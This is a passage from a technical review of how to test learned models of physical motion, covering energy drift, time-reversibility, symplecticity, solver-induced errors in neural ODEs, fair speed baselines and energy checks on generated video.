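The derivative is taken along the motion, so it depends only on the present velocity v and force f. Training therefore needs no trajectories. One network covers every step size up to a chosen maximum.

The constant-energy test used paracetamol with 9-femtosecond steps. Total energy and angular momentum stayed constant for 500 picoseconds, but a filter adjusted the momenta after every step to restore both. The flat energy curve is therefore evidence that the filter works, not that the map conserves energy. The uncorrected argon run is much stronger evidence that the map conserves energy.

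The paper acknowledges that the map is only approximately symplectic. It links this to faults in some simulations with a Nosé–Hoover thermostat, which acts on all atoms together and adds no randomness that could hide the errors. Long simulations of alanine dipeptide sometimes became unstable at steps of around 10 femtoseconds, and the one-step error was not consistently larger in those cases. Held-out error is therefore an unreliable guide to stability for long-step models too.

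Predicting from the starting state avoids caustics, because each state has exactly one future. A C–H bond vibrates once in about 11 femtoseconds, so a 9-femtosecond step is past the first caustic of the midpoint method. On current evidence, the choice is between a symplectic map that can break down at certain step sizes and a more flexible map that needs constant correction.

### A symplectic penalty that did not help

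Gruver and colleagues found no real benefit from symplecticity in their 2022 study of pendulums. They trained neural ODEs with a penalty on the symplectic error of the learned rate of change F,

$$\left\lVert (J\,DF)^{\top}-J\,DF\right\rVert^2,$$

where DF is the Jacobian of F. The penalty is zero when F comes from a Hamiltonian. Even at the best penalty weight, the improvement on long test rollouts was negligible. For systems with more than a couple of coordinates, networks with a lower symplectic error tended to make worse predictions.

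This is good evidence that symplecticity does little for trajectory accuracy over moderate times, but it doesn't conflict with the results for atoms. Gruver and colleagues' rollouts were 20 times as long as the training trajectories, whereas the GeTe simulation applied its map 200,000 times. If a map expands area by one part in 100,000 per step, the area grows by 1% in 1,000 steps and by a factor of about 7 in 200,000 steps.

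They also scored the distance between predicted and true states. A symplectic model can score badly if it runs slightly fast or slow, like the spring that is 0.1% too soft. The atomic studies looked at energy drift and the temperatures of different elements, which are most affected by small errors of constant sign.

Training trades a symplecticity penalty off against the fit to the data, so some symplectic error remains, while a generating function leaves none once the iterations converge. The neural ODE experiment also did not test a long-step map, because a solver integrates the ODE in small steps. To test whether approximate symplecticity is enough, one could add a penalty based on random pairs of displacements to a model like FlashMD and run it for hundreds of thousands of steps without rescaling.

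## Small models that pass one test and fail another

Energy conservation and time-reversibility are independent, so a model can pass the test for one and fail the test for the other. The examples below are simple enough that every result has a formula. The true system is a unit mass on a spring in a plane, with position **r** = (x, y) and acceleration −**r**. Each model has one error of relative size ε, with ε = 0.001 in the numerical results. Unless stated otherwise, the mass starts on a counterclockwise circle of radius 1 at speed 1, so its energy H = ½v² + ½r² is 1. The results are for exact solutions of each model's equations, so there is no integrator error.

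*Paradoxes of dissipation-induced destabilization or who opened Whitney's umbrella?* (2009), a paper on mechanical stability, sorts linear forces into four kinds. For this spring, they are a change in stiffness, a force that pushes the mass around the centre, a sideways force proportional to velocity, and friction. Any small linear error that treats all directions alike is a sum of these four. The first two depend only on position, so a model with either error passes the round trip, while a model with either of the other two fails it. Energy drifts with the force around the centre and with friction, but not with the other two. A model can therefore pass both tests, fail both, or pass either one alone.

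Hänseroth and Dreßler checked their suite in a similar way, using a deliberately faulty Lennard-Jones potential for each of the fourteen tests. Three of these potentials had exactly correct energies and forces because the fault was in the stress.

### A rotating force

Suppose that a network has learned

$$\mathbf F=-\mathbf r+\varepsilon(-y,\,x).$$

On the unit circle, **r** = (cos θ, sin θ) and a small counterclockwise step is (−sin θ, cos θ)dθ. The spring force is perpendicular to the step and does no work, so the work around the circle is

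$$W=\int_0^{2\pi}\varepsilon(\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta)\,d\theta=2\pi\varepsilon\approx 0.0063.$$

The Jacobian of the force and its asymmetry ratio λ are

$$\mathbf J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2+2\varepsilon^2}}\approx\varepsilon.$$

The true energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\varepsilon\,(x v_y-y v_x)=\varepsilon L,$$

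where L is the angular momentum. On a counterclockwise circle L equals H, so the energy grows as exp(εt) and reaches 2.7 times its initial value at t = 1,000. On a clockwise circle L equals −H, and the energy shrinks as exp(−εt).

A straight swing through the centre is an equal mix of the two circular motions, so its energy grows as the average of the two exponentials. After 100 time units its energy has risen by 0.5%, compared with 10.5% for the counterclockwise circle. A drift test from one starting state could therefore show a large gain, almost no change or a loss. The average of the two exponentials is always above 1, so gains outweigh losses in the long run.

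The model passes the round-trip test exactly, because its force depends only on position. On the way back the mass moves clockwise, and the force removes all the energy it added. Negative friction, εv, gives the same force on the outward leg, since **v** = (−y, x) on this circle. But it keeps adding energy after the reversal, so it fails the test.

The rotating force also preserves volume in the space of states, a property that *Integrable curl-force Hamiltonians* (2026) notes for all forces of this kind. And the model does conserve something. In *On Geometrical Couplings of Dissipation and Curl Forces*, Esen, Guha and Gümral (2021) give a conserved quantity for these equations, which come from a model of a rotating shaft:

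$$\tfrac12(v_x^2-v_y^2)+\tfrac12(x^2-y^2)+\varepsilon xy.$$

The conserved quantity is the energy in x minus the energy in y, plus a small correction. Both energies can grow together while their difference stays fixed, so finding a conserved quantity is not evidence that a model conserves energy.

### Loop work without lasting drift

Bigi and colleagues measured a λ of 0.004 for direct-force PET. With ε set to that value, this spring would double its energy every 28 orbits. Their simulated water heated far more slowly, by about 2 degrees in the time an O–H bond takes to vibrate 28 times (about 0.3 picoseconds).

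Unequal frequencies are probably part of the reason. Esen and colleagues cite Merkin's theorem that a force of this kind destabilises a system whose frequencies are equal. If the spring is stiffer in y than in x, the stability formula in *Analysis of squeal noise and mode coupling instabilities* (2008) implies that the motion grows only when the stiffnesses differ by less than 2ε.

Adding the same rotating force, with ε = 0.001, to a true spring that is 1% stiffer in y still gives work of 0.0063 around the unit circle. But the x and y motions gradually fall out of step, and the angular momentum L changes sign before the energy has grown much. The energy then oscillates between about 0.83 and 1.25 times its initial value, with a period of about 200 orbits. Because it rises for nearly 60 orbits at the start, a shorter test would show a steady drift.

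A non-conservative force does not always cause a lasting drift, but it has more ways to do so in a large system with many nearly equal frequencies. Hänseroth and Dreßler added a rotating force with an average error of only 0.084 eV/Å to a 13-atom Lennard-Jones cluster. The median vibration then had 161 times the correct average potential energy, even with a thermostat.

### A sideways force

A charge in a magnetic field feels a force at right angles to its velocity. With a small force of this kind, the model is

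$$\mathbf F=-\mathbf r+\varepsilon(-v_y,\,v_x).$$

The extra force does no work along any path, closed or open, at any speed, because its dot product with **v** is −v_xv_y + v_yv_x = 0. The model therefore conserves the true energy exactly.

To find the orbits, write the position as a complex number z = x + iy. The equation of motion becomes z″ = −z + iεz′, and trying z = exp(iνt) gives

$$\nu^2-\varepsilon\nu-1=0,\qquad \nu=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\pm\sqrt{1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}}.$$

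A counterclockwise orbit therefore turns at a rate of about 1 + ε/2 and a clockwise one at about 1 − ε/2. In a round trip with T time units each way, the mass advances by (1 + ε/2)T and then goes back by only (1 − ε/2)T. It ends up an angle εT past its starting point, at a distance of

$$d=2\left|\sin\frac{\varepsilon T}{2}\right|,$$

apart from a correction of order ε that does not grow. For T = 100, the return error is 0.10. A straight swing has the same error, because its direction turns counterclockwise on both legs. At T = 2π/ε, about 6,283, the mass has gone once too often around the circle and the error is almost zero, so it is worth trying more than one length.

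A correct model of a system in a magnetic field should fail this test. Faedi and Sharma (2026), in *Velocity and force autocorrelations in Brownian dynamics with a Lorentz force*, point out that the motion becomes reversible again if the field is reversed along with the velocities. Carbone and Rondoni (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for time reversal symmetry*, list 20 candidate reversal operations for a single particle, and some work without changing the field. One of these changes the signs of y and v_x and leaves x and v_y unchanged.

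The results swap when that operation replaces the ordinary velocity reversal. The sideways-force model now returns exactly to its start, but the rotating-force model does not, because the mass still moves counterclockwise after the operation and keeps gaining energy. After 100 time units each way, its orbit is 10.5% too large. The true spring passes both versions of the test and each faulty model fails one, so running both would detect either fault.

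### A spring that is slightly too stiff

The model **F** = −(1 + ε)**r** behaves like the slightly soft spring described earlier, except that it runs fast instead of slow. Its forces are conservative, and it is time-reversible and symplectic. Its frequency is √(1 + ε), which is about 1 + ε/2, so the mass gets steadily ahead of the true motion:

$$\text{phase error}\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon t.$$

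At t = 1,000 the phase error is half a radian. Finding this fault requires comparing the model with the true system, for example using the reference forces or the measured frequency.

You also can't identify the cause of the phase error from the error alone. On the counterclockwise circle, the sideways force equals −ε**r**, so it has almost exactly the same effect as the extra stiffness. After a velocity reversal, the sideways force points outwards, while the extra stiffness still pulls inwards.

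### Rescaled speeds

Rescaling the rotating-force model's velocity after every step to restore the true energy, as Bigi and colleagues did with FlashMD, makes the energy curve flat by construction.

When the steps are short, rescaling removes the force error along the motion but leaves the sideways error. On a circular orbit, the rotating force lies entirely along the motion, so rescaling cancels it and the model looks perfect. On a straight swing, the rotating force is entirely sideways, so rescaling does nothing at first.

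Consider a mass released from rest at x = 1. The true motion is a straight swing with zero angular momentum forever. In the rescaled model, averaging over each swing gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\varepsilon\,(H-|L|),\qquad L=H\left(1-e^{-\varepsilon t}\right).$$

The straight swing slowly becomes an ellipse and then a counterclockwise circle, while the energy stays constant. By t = 1,000, the angular momentum is 63% of the maximum possible at that energy. The mass is up to 0.34 from its correct position, although the timing of the swing is still right.

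This model also passes the round-trip test, apart from an error that shrinks with the step size. Reversing the velocity flips the signs of both the work and the correction, so the acceleration stays the same. But nearly every starting state with a given energy ends up on the same circle, so the model does not preserve volume and can't be symplectic. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) cites a general result that a fixed-step integrator cannot preserve both energy and the symplectic property unless it reproduces the exact solution.

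Computing the loop work of the forces before rescaling would reveal the fault, as would tracking the angular momentum. Bigi and colleagues found the equivalent sign in water, where hydrogen and oxygen had unequal temperatures after rescaling.

### A model that predicts no motion

A model that outputs its input position and velocity unchanged conserves energy exactly. It also passes the round-trip test, because the two velocity reversals cancel, and it is symplectic, because its Jacobian is the identity matrix. It applies no force, so the work around any loop is zero.

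For a body moving at speed 1 on a circular orbit of radius 1, a model that predicts no motion has a position error of 2 sin(½), or 0.96, after one time unit, which is nearly the radius of the orbit. But if the test data are 0.01 time units apart, its one-step error is only 0.01, and closer spacing makes it smaller. A small one-step error therefore means little unless it is far below the error of this motionless forecast. A direct check is to compare the rate of change of the predicted position with the predicted velocity.

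### The models and tests together

The table gives the largest position error in the first time unit, the energy at t = 1,000 divided by its initial value, and the work done in moving the mass very slowly around the unit circle. The round-trip column gives the distance from the start after 100 time units each way, and the last column gives the phase error in radians at t = 1,000. The rescaled model starts from the straight swing, and its loop work is calculated from the forces before rescaling.

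Detecting every fault in these six models takes at least three of the five tests. Only the loop work detects the rescaled model, and only the phase error detects the stiff spring. Detecting negative friction takes either the energy test or the round trip.

| Model | Short-horizon error | Energy ratio | Closed-loop work | Round-trip error | Long-run phase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating force | 0.00045 | 2.7 | 0.0063 | 0 | below 0.001 |
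| Sideways force | 0.00045 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Spring too stiff | 0.00045 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rotating force with rescaled speeds | 0.00042 | 1 | 0.0063 | 0 with short steps | about 0 |
| No motion | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Negative friction | 0.00045 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |

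## Comparison with standard integrators

Running a standard integrator alongside a learned model shows how much of the energy drift comes from the integrator. It also shows whether the model has learned a continuous law of motion or only a rule that works at the time step used in training, and whether the model is worth using, given what an ordinary solver can do in the same computing time.

### The control run

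To measure how much of the energy drift comes from the integrator, a researcher repeats the test with the known forces in place of the learned ones, keeping the integrator, step size, numerical precision, starting states and run length the same. Only drift clearly above the level in this control run is evidence against the model.

The signs of the two drifts matter as well as their sizes, because an integrator that loses energy can hide a model that gains it. Classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) is a common example. It evaluates the rate of change four times per step and combines the results, and it is accurate enough that people often treat its output as exact. For the unit spring, write the state as the complex number u = x − iv, so that u′ = iu and the energy is ½|u|². An exact step multiplies u by e^(ih). RK4 multiplies it by the first five terms of the series for that exponential:

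$$R=1+ih-\tfrac{h^2}{2}-\tfrac{ih^3}{6}+\tfrac{h^4}{24},\qquad |R|^2=1-\tfrac{h^6}{72}+\tfrac{h^8}{576}.$$

Each step therefore loses about h⁶/72 of the energy. At h = 0.1 that is 1.4 parts in 100 million, or 1.4% over a million steps.

The loss grows very quickly with the step size. The table compares RK4 solutions up to t = 1,000 for the true spring and the earlier spring with slight negative friction, x'' = −x + 0.001v.

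| Step size | True spring: final energy divided by initial energy | Negative friction: final energy divided by initial energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

At a step of 0.6, or about ten steps per swing, the faulty model seems to conserve energy fairly well. A control run that simulates the true spring under the same conditions would prevent testers from accepting this result, because the simulated spring loses nearly two-thirds of its energy.

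RK4's energy loss per step grows as the sixth power of the frequency, so in a system with several vibrations, the fastest lose energy first. With a step of 0.5 femtoseconds, an O–H bond in water would lose about 2.7% of its vibrational energy per picosecond.

RK4 can still be the better choice for a short run. It needs four force evaluations per step, so RK4 with a step of 0.4 takes about as much computation as velocity Verlet with a step of 0.1. On the unit spring, RK4 has the smaller energy error for about three oscillations. After that, its accumulated energy loss exceeds velocity Verlet's largest energy fluctuation, which stays at 0.25%.

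For atoms, the known forces come from quantum-mechanical calculations that are too slow for a long control run. A practical substitute is to run the same software with a simple force formula that gives similar vibration frequencies. This shows how much energy drift the step size and numerical precision cause.

### Laws that fit only one time step

Researchers often have only a series of observed states to train on, not rates of change, so they pass the network's output through a solver for one data interval and compare the result with the next observation. The loss is smallest when the network and the solver together reproduce the data, so the network learns a law whose error cancels the solver's error.

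The spring shows how this works. Suppose that the observations are a time Δt apart and the solver is explicit Euler with one step per interval. If the network has learned the law u′ = wu, Euler multiplies u by 1 + wΔt, and a perfect fit requires

$$1+w\,\Delta t=e^{i\Delta t},\qquad w\approx i-\tfrac{\Delta t}{2}.$$

The correct value is w = i. The extra −Δt/2 in the learned value acts as friction, which exactly offsets the energy that Euler adds. With Δt = 0.1, a rollout at the training step matches every observation and keeps the energy constant, so an energy test run only at that step would miss the friction. If an accurate solver integrates the same learned law, the energy falls by 47% in a single swing.

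Terakawa, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *An Error Analysis Framework for Neural Network Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, point out that the error is harmless if the user always keeps the solver and step size used in training. It matters when the user changes the step size, switches to a solver that adjusts its own step size, or connects the model to another with a different step size. It also matters if the user wants to learn a property of the system, such as its friction.

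### The convergence test

Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, adapted a standard check on numerical solvers to detect this problem. Their test works as follows:

1. Train the network through a solver on data spaced Δt apart.
2. Run the trained network on a held-out trajectory with step Δt, and record the error.
3. Repeat the run with many other step sizes h, both larger and smaller, without retraining.
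4. Pass the network if no step smaller than Δt gives an error noticeably larger than the one at Δt.

If the network has learned a continuous law, shortening the step h reduces the solver's error in proportion to h for Euler, h² for the midpoint method and h⁴ for RK4. The total error then levels off at the error that training left in the law. If the network has learned only a rule for one step size, its error dips sharply at h = Δt. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the difference easy to see, since the failing networks had errors orders of magnitude larger at small steps.

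The table gives their results for the spring. The number in brackets is the error that a perfect fit would leave in the learned rate w, calculated from each solver's leading term: Δt/2, Δt²/6 and Δt⁴/120.

| Data spacing | Trained through Euler | Trained through midpoint | Trained through RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | fails (0.005) | passes (0.00002) | passes (below 10⁻⁹) |
| 0.2 | fails (0.1) | fails (0.007) | passes (0.00001) |
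| 0.5 | fails (0.25) | fails (0.04) | fails (0.0005) |

The predicted error is at least 0.0005 for every failure and at most 0.00002 for every pass, so the theory explains the pattern well. On the pendulum, the Euler network failed at a spacing of 0.01, the midpoint network at 0.05 and the RK4 network at 0.5. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues described the pendulum by its x and y coordinates instead of its angle, which makes the equations harder to solve, the Euler network failed at 0.001 and the midpoint network at 0.1.

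A badly trained network may also pass at a spacing where a nearly perfect one fails, because the test detects the solver's influence only if that influence exceeds the other errors left by training. The error at h = Δt should therefore appear alongside the test result.

A model trained without a solver can still have the same problem. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also tested SINDy, a method that fits a short formula to estimated rates of change. When they estimated each rate from two neighbouring observations, the formula failed in the same way as the Euler network, because the two calculations are algebraically the same. The formula passed when they used a five-point estimate instead.

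A useful second check is to change the solver instead of the step size. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues, 2020) reports that a pendulum network trained with the midpoint method still worked with RK4, and became much more accurate at long steps. A network trained with Euler's method became far less accurate with either midpoint or RK4, even at its original step size.

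*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar criterion, that replacing the training solver with one of equal or smaller numerical error should not make the model worse. The paper tested this mostly on classification. In one task, a particle with friction moves through a landscape with three valleys, and the network must predict where it will come to rest. Networks trained with steps of 1/256 gave smooth paths. When the training steps were 1/8, the computed paths crossed, which is impossible for exact solutions of a fixed law, and accuracy dropped sharply when a more accurate solver replaced the original.

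For each dataset, Ott and colleagues found a critical step size below which the choice of solver stopped mattering. They also gave an algorithm for finding it during training. Every 50 iterations, it compares the network's accuracy under the training solver and a better one, then shortens the step if the better solver does worse and lengthens it otherwise. On the three-valley task this needed an average of 43 network evaluations per pass, in line with the 33 to 65 that a full search suggested, although accuracy was slightly lower (76.5% compared with 79.0%). However, classification is a lenient test, because a particle can lose energy at the wrong rate and still end up in the right valley.

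Passing either test means only that the network has learned some continuous law. The spring with slight negative friction would pass both, since its error comes from the law and doesn't grow as the step shrinks. The convergence test also needs predictable trajectories, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues limited theirs to non-chaotic systems. Interatomic potentials trained directly on reference forces don't become tied to a solver's step size during training, because that training uses no solver. A long-step model with one fixed step has no continuous law to test.

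### A damped pendulum that gains energy

RK4 has the opposite effect to Euler. Because RK4 loses energy on the spring, a network trained through it has to learn a law that gains energy by about Δt⁵/72 per unit of time. Terakawa and colleagues demonstrated this with an undamped oscillation sampled only about four times per swing. They trained a network through RK4 on 10,000 pairs of states, then integrated the learned law with an accurate solver. The frequency was nearly right, but the swings kept growing. With their settings, a network that fit the data perfectly would make the amplitude grow by about 6% per data interval.

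In *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, Lu and Tsai (2025) trained a network through an RK4 integrator on samples from a pendulum with friction. The network fitted the samples closely, but when they solved its learned equations of motion accurately, the swings grew instead of dying away.

Their explanation generalises the condition for the spring. If the true motion near some state follows u′ = λu, and one solver step of length h multiplies u by p(λh), a perfect fit gives a learned rate λ̂ that satisfies

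$$p(\hat\lambda h)=e^{\lambda h}.$$

The real part of λ̂ is the rate at which the learned motion grows or decays. When the true motion is decaying, the right-hand side has magnitude less than 1, so λ̂h must lie in the solver's stability region, the set of values for which the numerical solution does not grow. For some solvers that region includes values with a positive real part, so a learned law whose exact solutions grow can fit decaying data.

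Lu and Tsai also trained networks on a damped pendulum using four other solvers, with observations 0.1 time units apart. The growth rates below come from solving their condition for small swings of that pendulum. Implicit Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step, and implicit midpoint uses the rate of change halfway between the old and new states.

| Solver used in training | Growth rate of the swings under the learned law |
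|---|---|
| None (true pendulum) | −0.010 |
| Explicit Euler | −0.50 |
| Implicit Euler | +0.48 |
| Implicit midpoint | −0.010 |
| RK4 | −0.010 |

The first three solvers behaved as predicted. Explicit Euler led to far too much damping, implicit Euler to much larger swings, and implicit midpoint to the most accurate motion. Implicit Euler removes energy, which makes it one of the most stable solvers for ordinary simulation but a poor choice for training.

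The RK4 result is harder to explain. At a spacing of 0.1, the energy that the learned law should gain is about 150 times smaller than the energy the pendulum loses to friction. The gain would exceed the loss only at a spacing of nearly 0.3, or about seven observations per swing. If the RK4 example also used a spacing of 0.1, something else must have caused most of the growth. One possible cause is the use of a single trajectory, which, as Lu and Tsai acknowledge, leaves the learned law poorly determined away from the sampled points. Another is that the condition has four solutions for RK4, and Terakawa and colleagues warn that a network may learn one that is nothing like the true law.

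Lu and Tsai recommend implicit midpoint when it is unknown whether a system has friction, and say that a shorter step does not in general cure the problem. They are right about the sign for a frictionless system, where RK4 leaves some spurious growth at any short step, but that growth falls by a factor of 32 each time the step halves. With friction, a shorter step can also correct the sign. In another of their experiments, on a wave that spreads out as it travels, the true spreading coefficient was 0.01. Training through implicit Euler gave −0.0100 with a step of 0.01, which would make the wave grow, but +0.0080 with a step of 0.001.

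Implicit midpoint also has limits, because a solver that treats the training data correctly doesn't make the learned law conservative in other regions. Lu and Tsai used it to train a network on a predator-prey model in which every starting point leads to its own closed orbit. The learned law kept the orbit in the data closed, but trajectories that started elsewhere spiralled towards it.

### Equal accuracy or equal computing time

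A model that passes every physical test may still not be worth using. If the forces are known and easy to compute, as for a pendulum, a network that imitates them will usually be slower than the formula. Experiments on such systems are useful for testing methods, but they don't show that a learned model saves time.

A fair comparison plots error against computing time for a standard solver at many step sizes and places the learned model on the same plot. Suppose a learned map follows the unit spring with an energy error of 1%. Velocity Verlet has an energy error of up to h²/4, so it reaches 1% at h = 0.2, which takes about 31 force evaluations per swing. The map saves time only if it simulates a swing faster than the solver can do those 31 evaluations. If the training data came from velocity Verlet with h = 0.001, using that solver at its original step size as the baseline would mean 6,283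 evaluations per swing and would overstate the map's speedup by a factor of 200.

The result also depends on which error is measured. At h = 0.2, velocity Verlet runs about 0.17% fast, so it is a radian ahead after roughly 100 swings. A researcher who needs accurate timing would have to use a shorter step, which takes more computation and would make Verlet easier for the map to beat. The reference solution must also be more accurate than both the map and Verlet. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) is about learned solvers that are more accurate than their training data, and a comparison that treats those data as the truth would count the improvement as an error.

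For a model that simulates atoms with long time steps, the right baseline is velocity Verlet with the same potential and the longest step that gives the required accuracy. The fairer figure for FlashMD given earlier uses this baseline.

The best evidence on how often researchers get this wrong comes from fluid simulation. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related systems, and that compare its speed with a standard method. They applied two rules:

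- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- The standard method must be an efficient one for that problem.

Of the 82 such articles found, 76 claimed that the learned solver did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that results were similar or mixed. Of the 76 claims of success, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

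McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the learned solver in seven. The 80-fold speed-up that Kochkov and colleagues claimed for two-dimensional flow became a slight slowdown, and a 24-fold speed-up by Lu and colleagues became a tenfold slowdown. Li and colleagues' thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence, though by their own account not proof, that researchers leave out unfavorable results. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 61 mentioned speed or amount of computation relative to those solvers in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are usually much slower than standard solvers at this task, only 5 abstracts mentioned relative speed.

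The counts don't directly apply to models of atoms or planets. The review covers only fluid-related equations and articles available by April 2023, and two reviewers graded the baselines using their own judgment of what counts as efficient. In atomic simulation, the usual alternative is a quantum-mechanical calculation, which is so slow that an interatomic potential can save time even against a well-chosen baseline. But the first pitfall applies wherever a very accurate solver generates the training data, which includes most of the small mechanical systems used to test learned dynamics.

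Later researchers have broadly accepted the criticism. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, agreed that fair comparison is a problem and called for stronger benchmarks. His solver was among the seven that lost to a stronger baseline. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) repeats the finding and attributes it partly to researchers from outside fluid mechanics, who may not know which numerical methods are most efficient.

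*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) retested one published learned solver and included its training time, which McGreivy and Hakim's two rules leave out. It ran the solver's code on five problems, with three random seeds each. On every non-trivial problem, the mean squared error was 2 to 40 times higher than the published value. Timed over the whole calculation, the learned solver never made up for its training time. If only the time spent inside the network is counted, it would have needed about 16 million solutions to do so.

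## Checking energy when the model works on images or unknown variables

Every energy test so far starts from positions and momenta. A model that predicts video outputs only pixels, and the hidden variables it carries from frame to frame have no fixed physical meaning, so neither can go into an energy formula. Researchers have mostly scored such models by pixel error, the mean squared difference between predicted and true images.

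Pixel error is a poor measure of how well a model predicts motion. Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, give the example of a ball on a spring, where a model that outputs a plain black image can have a lower error than one whose ball moves correctly but out of phase. On a dark background, the black image is wrong only where the ball should be, while an image with a misplaced ball is also wrong where the ball appears.

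### Tracking objects in generated video

One solution is to recover the positions from the pictures. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, filmed about 130 experiments with falling balls, pendulums, collisions and the like, and had video generators continue from the opening frames. Software tracked the centre of each object and estimated its velocity from the differences between frames. For a falling ball, the energy per unit mass is

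$$\frac{E}{m}=\tfrac12(v_x^2+v_y^2)+gy.$$

The score depends on the standard deviation of such quantities over the clip and is 1 when they are constant. Real recordings, which serve as a control, scored at least 0.90. They fell short of 1 because of tracking errors and small real effects such as air resistance. The best generator reached 0.66 on a combined score that also measures the fit to the equations of motion, but it had an advantage because it was given the last frame as well as the first.

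Energy errors account for only part of that gap, because clips in which the object vanishes, multiplies or stays still get a conservation score of zero. The rule is sensible, since a motionless ball would otherwise get a perfect score, but it means the score combines energy errors with failures to show a single moving object.

Checking energy has a clear advantage over comparing paths, which can differ even when the experiment is the same. Tragoudaras and colleagues compared pairs of real recordings of one projectile experiment and found an overlap of only 0.010, where 1 means identical, because the throws differed slightly. *PVBench* (2026) uses a similar energy check and estimates the scale of the scene in metres. Both energy checks need visible objects and a known energy formula.

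### SyMetric and valid prediction time

Earlier researchers looked at the hidden variables instead. Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *SyMetric*, studied a network that encodes images as hidden positions and momenta, moves them forward with a learned Hamiltonian, and decodes the result into new images. The hidden variables need not equal the true ones even if the model is perfect, because many coordinate systems describe the same motion. The SyMetric test therefore looks for a map F from hidden states to true states that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations:

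1. Fit F to recorded true states. About 100 trajectories are enough if F is a polynomial, but a neural network needs at least 640 times as much data.
2. Compute R², the share of the variation in the true states that F explains.
3. With M as the Jacobian of F and J as the fixed matrix in the symplectic condition, compute A = MJMᵀ and

$$\mathrm{Sym}=\text{mean squared entry of }\left(c\,AA^{\top}-I\right),$$

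where the constant c allows for a difference in scale. A model passes if R² is above 0.9 and Sym is below 0.05. For a system with one position and one momentum, a low Sym means that F scales areas by the same factor everywhere.

Both conditions are necessary. A model could store the starting state and a clock in its hidden positions, and a powerful decoder could memorise the image for each time. Its videos would be perfect and R² could be 1, but A would be zero because F does not depend on the hidden momenta. With several coordinates, Sym is weaker than the symplectic condition, because AAᵀ = I can also hold when A pairs two positions with each other.

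To check the measure, Higgins and colleagues used valid prediction time, the first step at which the predicted image differs from the true one by more than a threshold:

$$\mathrm{VPT}=\min\{t:\ \mathrm{MSE}(x_t,\hat x_t)>0.025\}.$$

They trained on 60-step sequences and tested on trajectories of 256 to 1,000 steps. They also ran the models backward with a negative time step and compared the images with the true past, but this comparison does not test time-reversibility.

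The table gives results for an improved version of the network, with VPT averaged over both directions and F fitted by a neural network.

| Dataset | VPT (steps) | R² | Sym | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 937 | 0.99 | 0.00 | yes |
| Spring, varied masses and colours | 568 | 0.96 | 0.03 | yes |
| Matching pennies (a two-player game) | 641 | 0.99 | 0.35 | no |
| Two bodies | 447 | 0.91 | 0.22 | no |
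| Pendulum | 85 | 0.54 | 1.76 | no |
| 16 particles | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | no |

Of the 13 datasets, only the two spring ones passed. Among the top fifth of models by VPT, pixel error on sequences of the training length had a rank correlation of 0.07 with VPT, compared with 0.59 for R² and 0.37 for Sym. Pixel error separated very good models from very bad ones, so it was unreliable mainly for choosing between models that already worked.

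SyMetric and VPT give conflicting results for the varied spring and matching pennies. Higgins and colleagues side with SyMetric. The varied-spring model slowly went out of phase because its estimate of the starting state was slightly off. This error greatly worsens the VPT score even though the dynamics are right. For matching pennies, they plotted the hidden motion, and it looked unlike the true motion. But they used F to make those plots, and SyMetric also relies on F, so the plots are not independent evidence for SyMetric.

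### Botev and colleagues' 17 datasets

Botev and colleagues used VPT to compare seven kinds of model on 17 datasets, including springs, pendulums, particles, games and a camera circling a room. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best. Only four of the models could run backward.

| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE trained in both directions | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural ODE trained forward only | 2.9 | 3.5 |
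| Discrete network that predicts the change in state | 3.0 | – |
| Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks | 4.2 to 4.5 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Discrete network that predicts the next state | 5.7 | – |
| Standard recurrent network | 5.7 | – |

A Lagrangian network learns a function of positions and velocities that generates the same motion as a Hamiltonian. Botev and colleagues conclude that continuity and time-reversibility helped most, and that models with a built-in Hamiltonian did no better than a neural ODE trained both forward and backward in time.

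The forward-only neural ODE ranks barely above its discrete counterpart, so there is little evidence that continuity helps. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state made a much larger difference. Training in both directions improved backward prediction enormously, as expected, and forward prediction a little. The forward-only neural ODE scored zero on backward prediction for most datasets. It had probably learned to move stray hidden states back towards familiar ones, so running time backward moves them further away.

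*LeHami*, from October 2026, tests a world model on two of these datasets. A world model is a network that predicts future observations so that a software agent can plan. This one updates its hidden state with symplectic steps, and the paper compares it with two unconstrained networks that use the same encoder. After 50 steps on the spring, the distance between rollouts that started from different frames had shrunk to 73% of the true distance in one unconstrained network and 83% in the other, as it would with friction. In the symplectic model, the distance had grown to 110% of the true value, and the position error was less than half that of the unconstrained networks.

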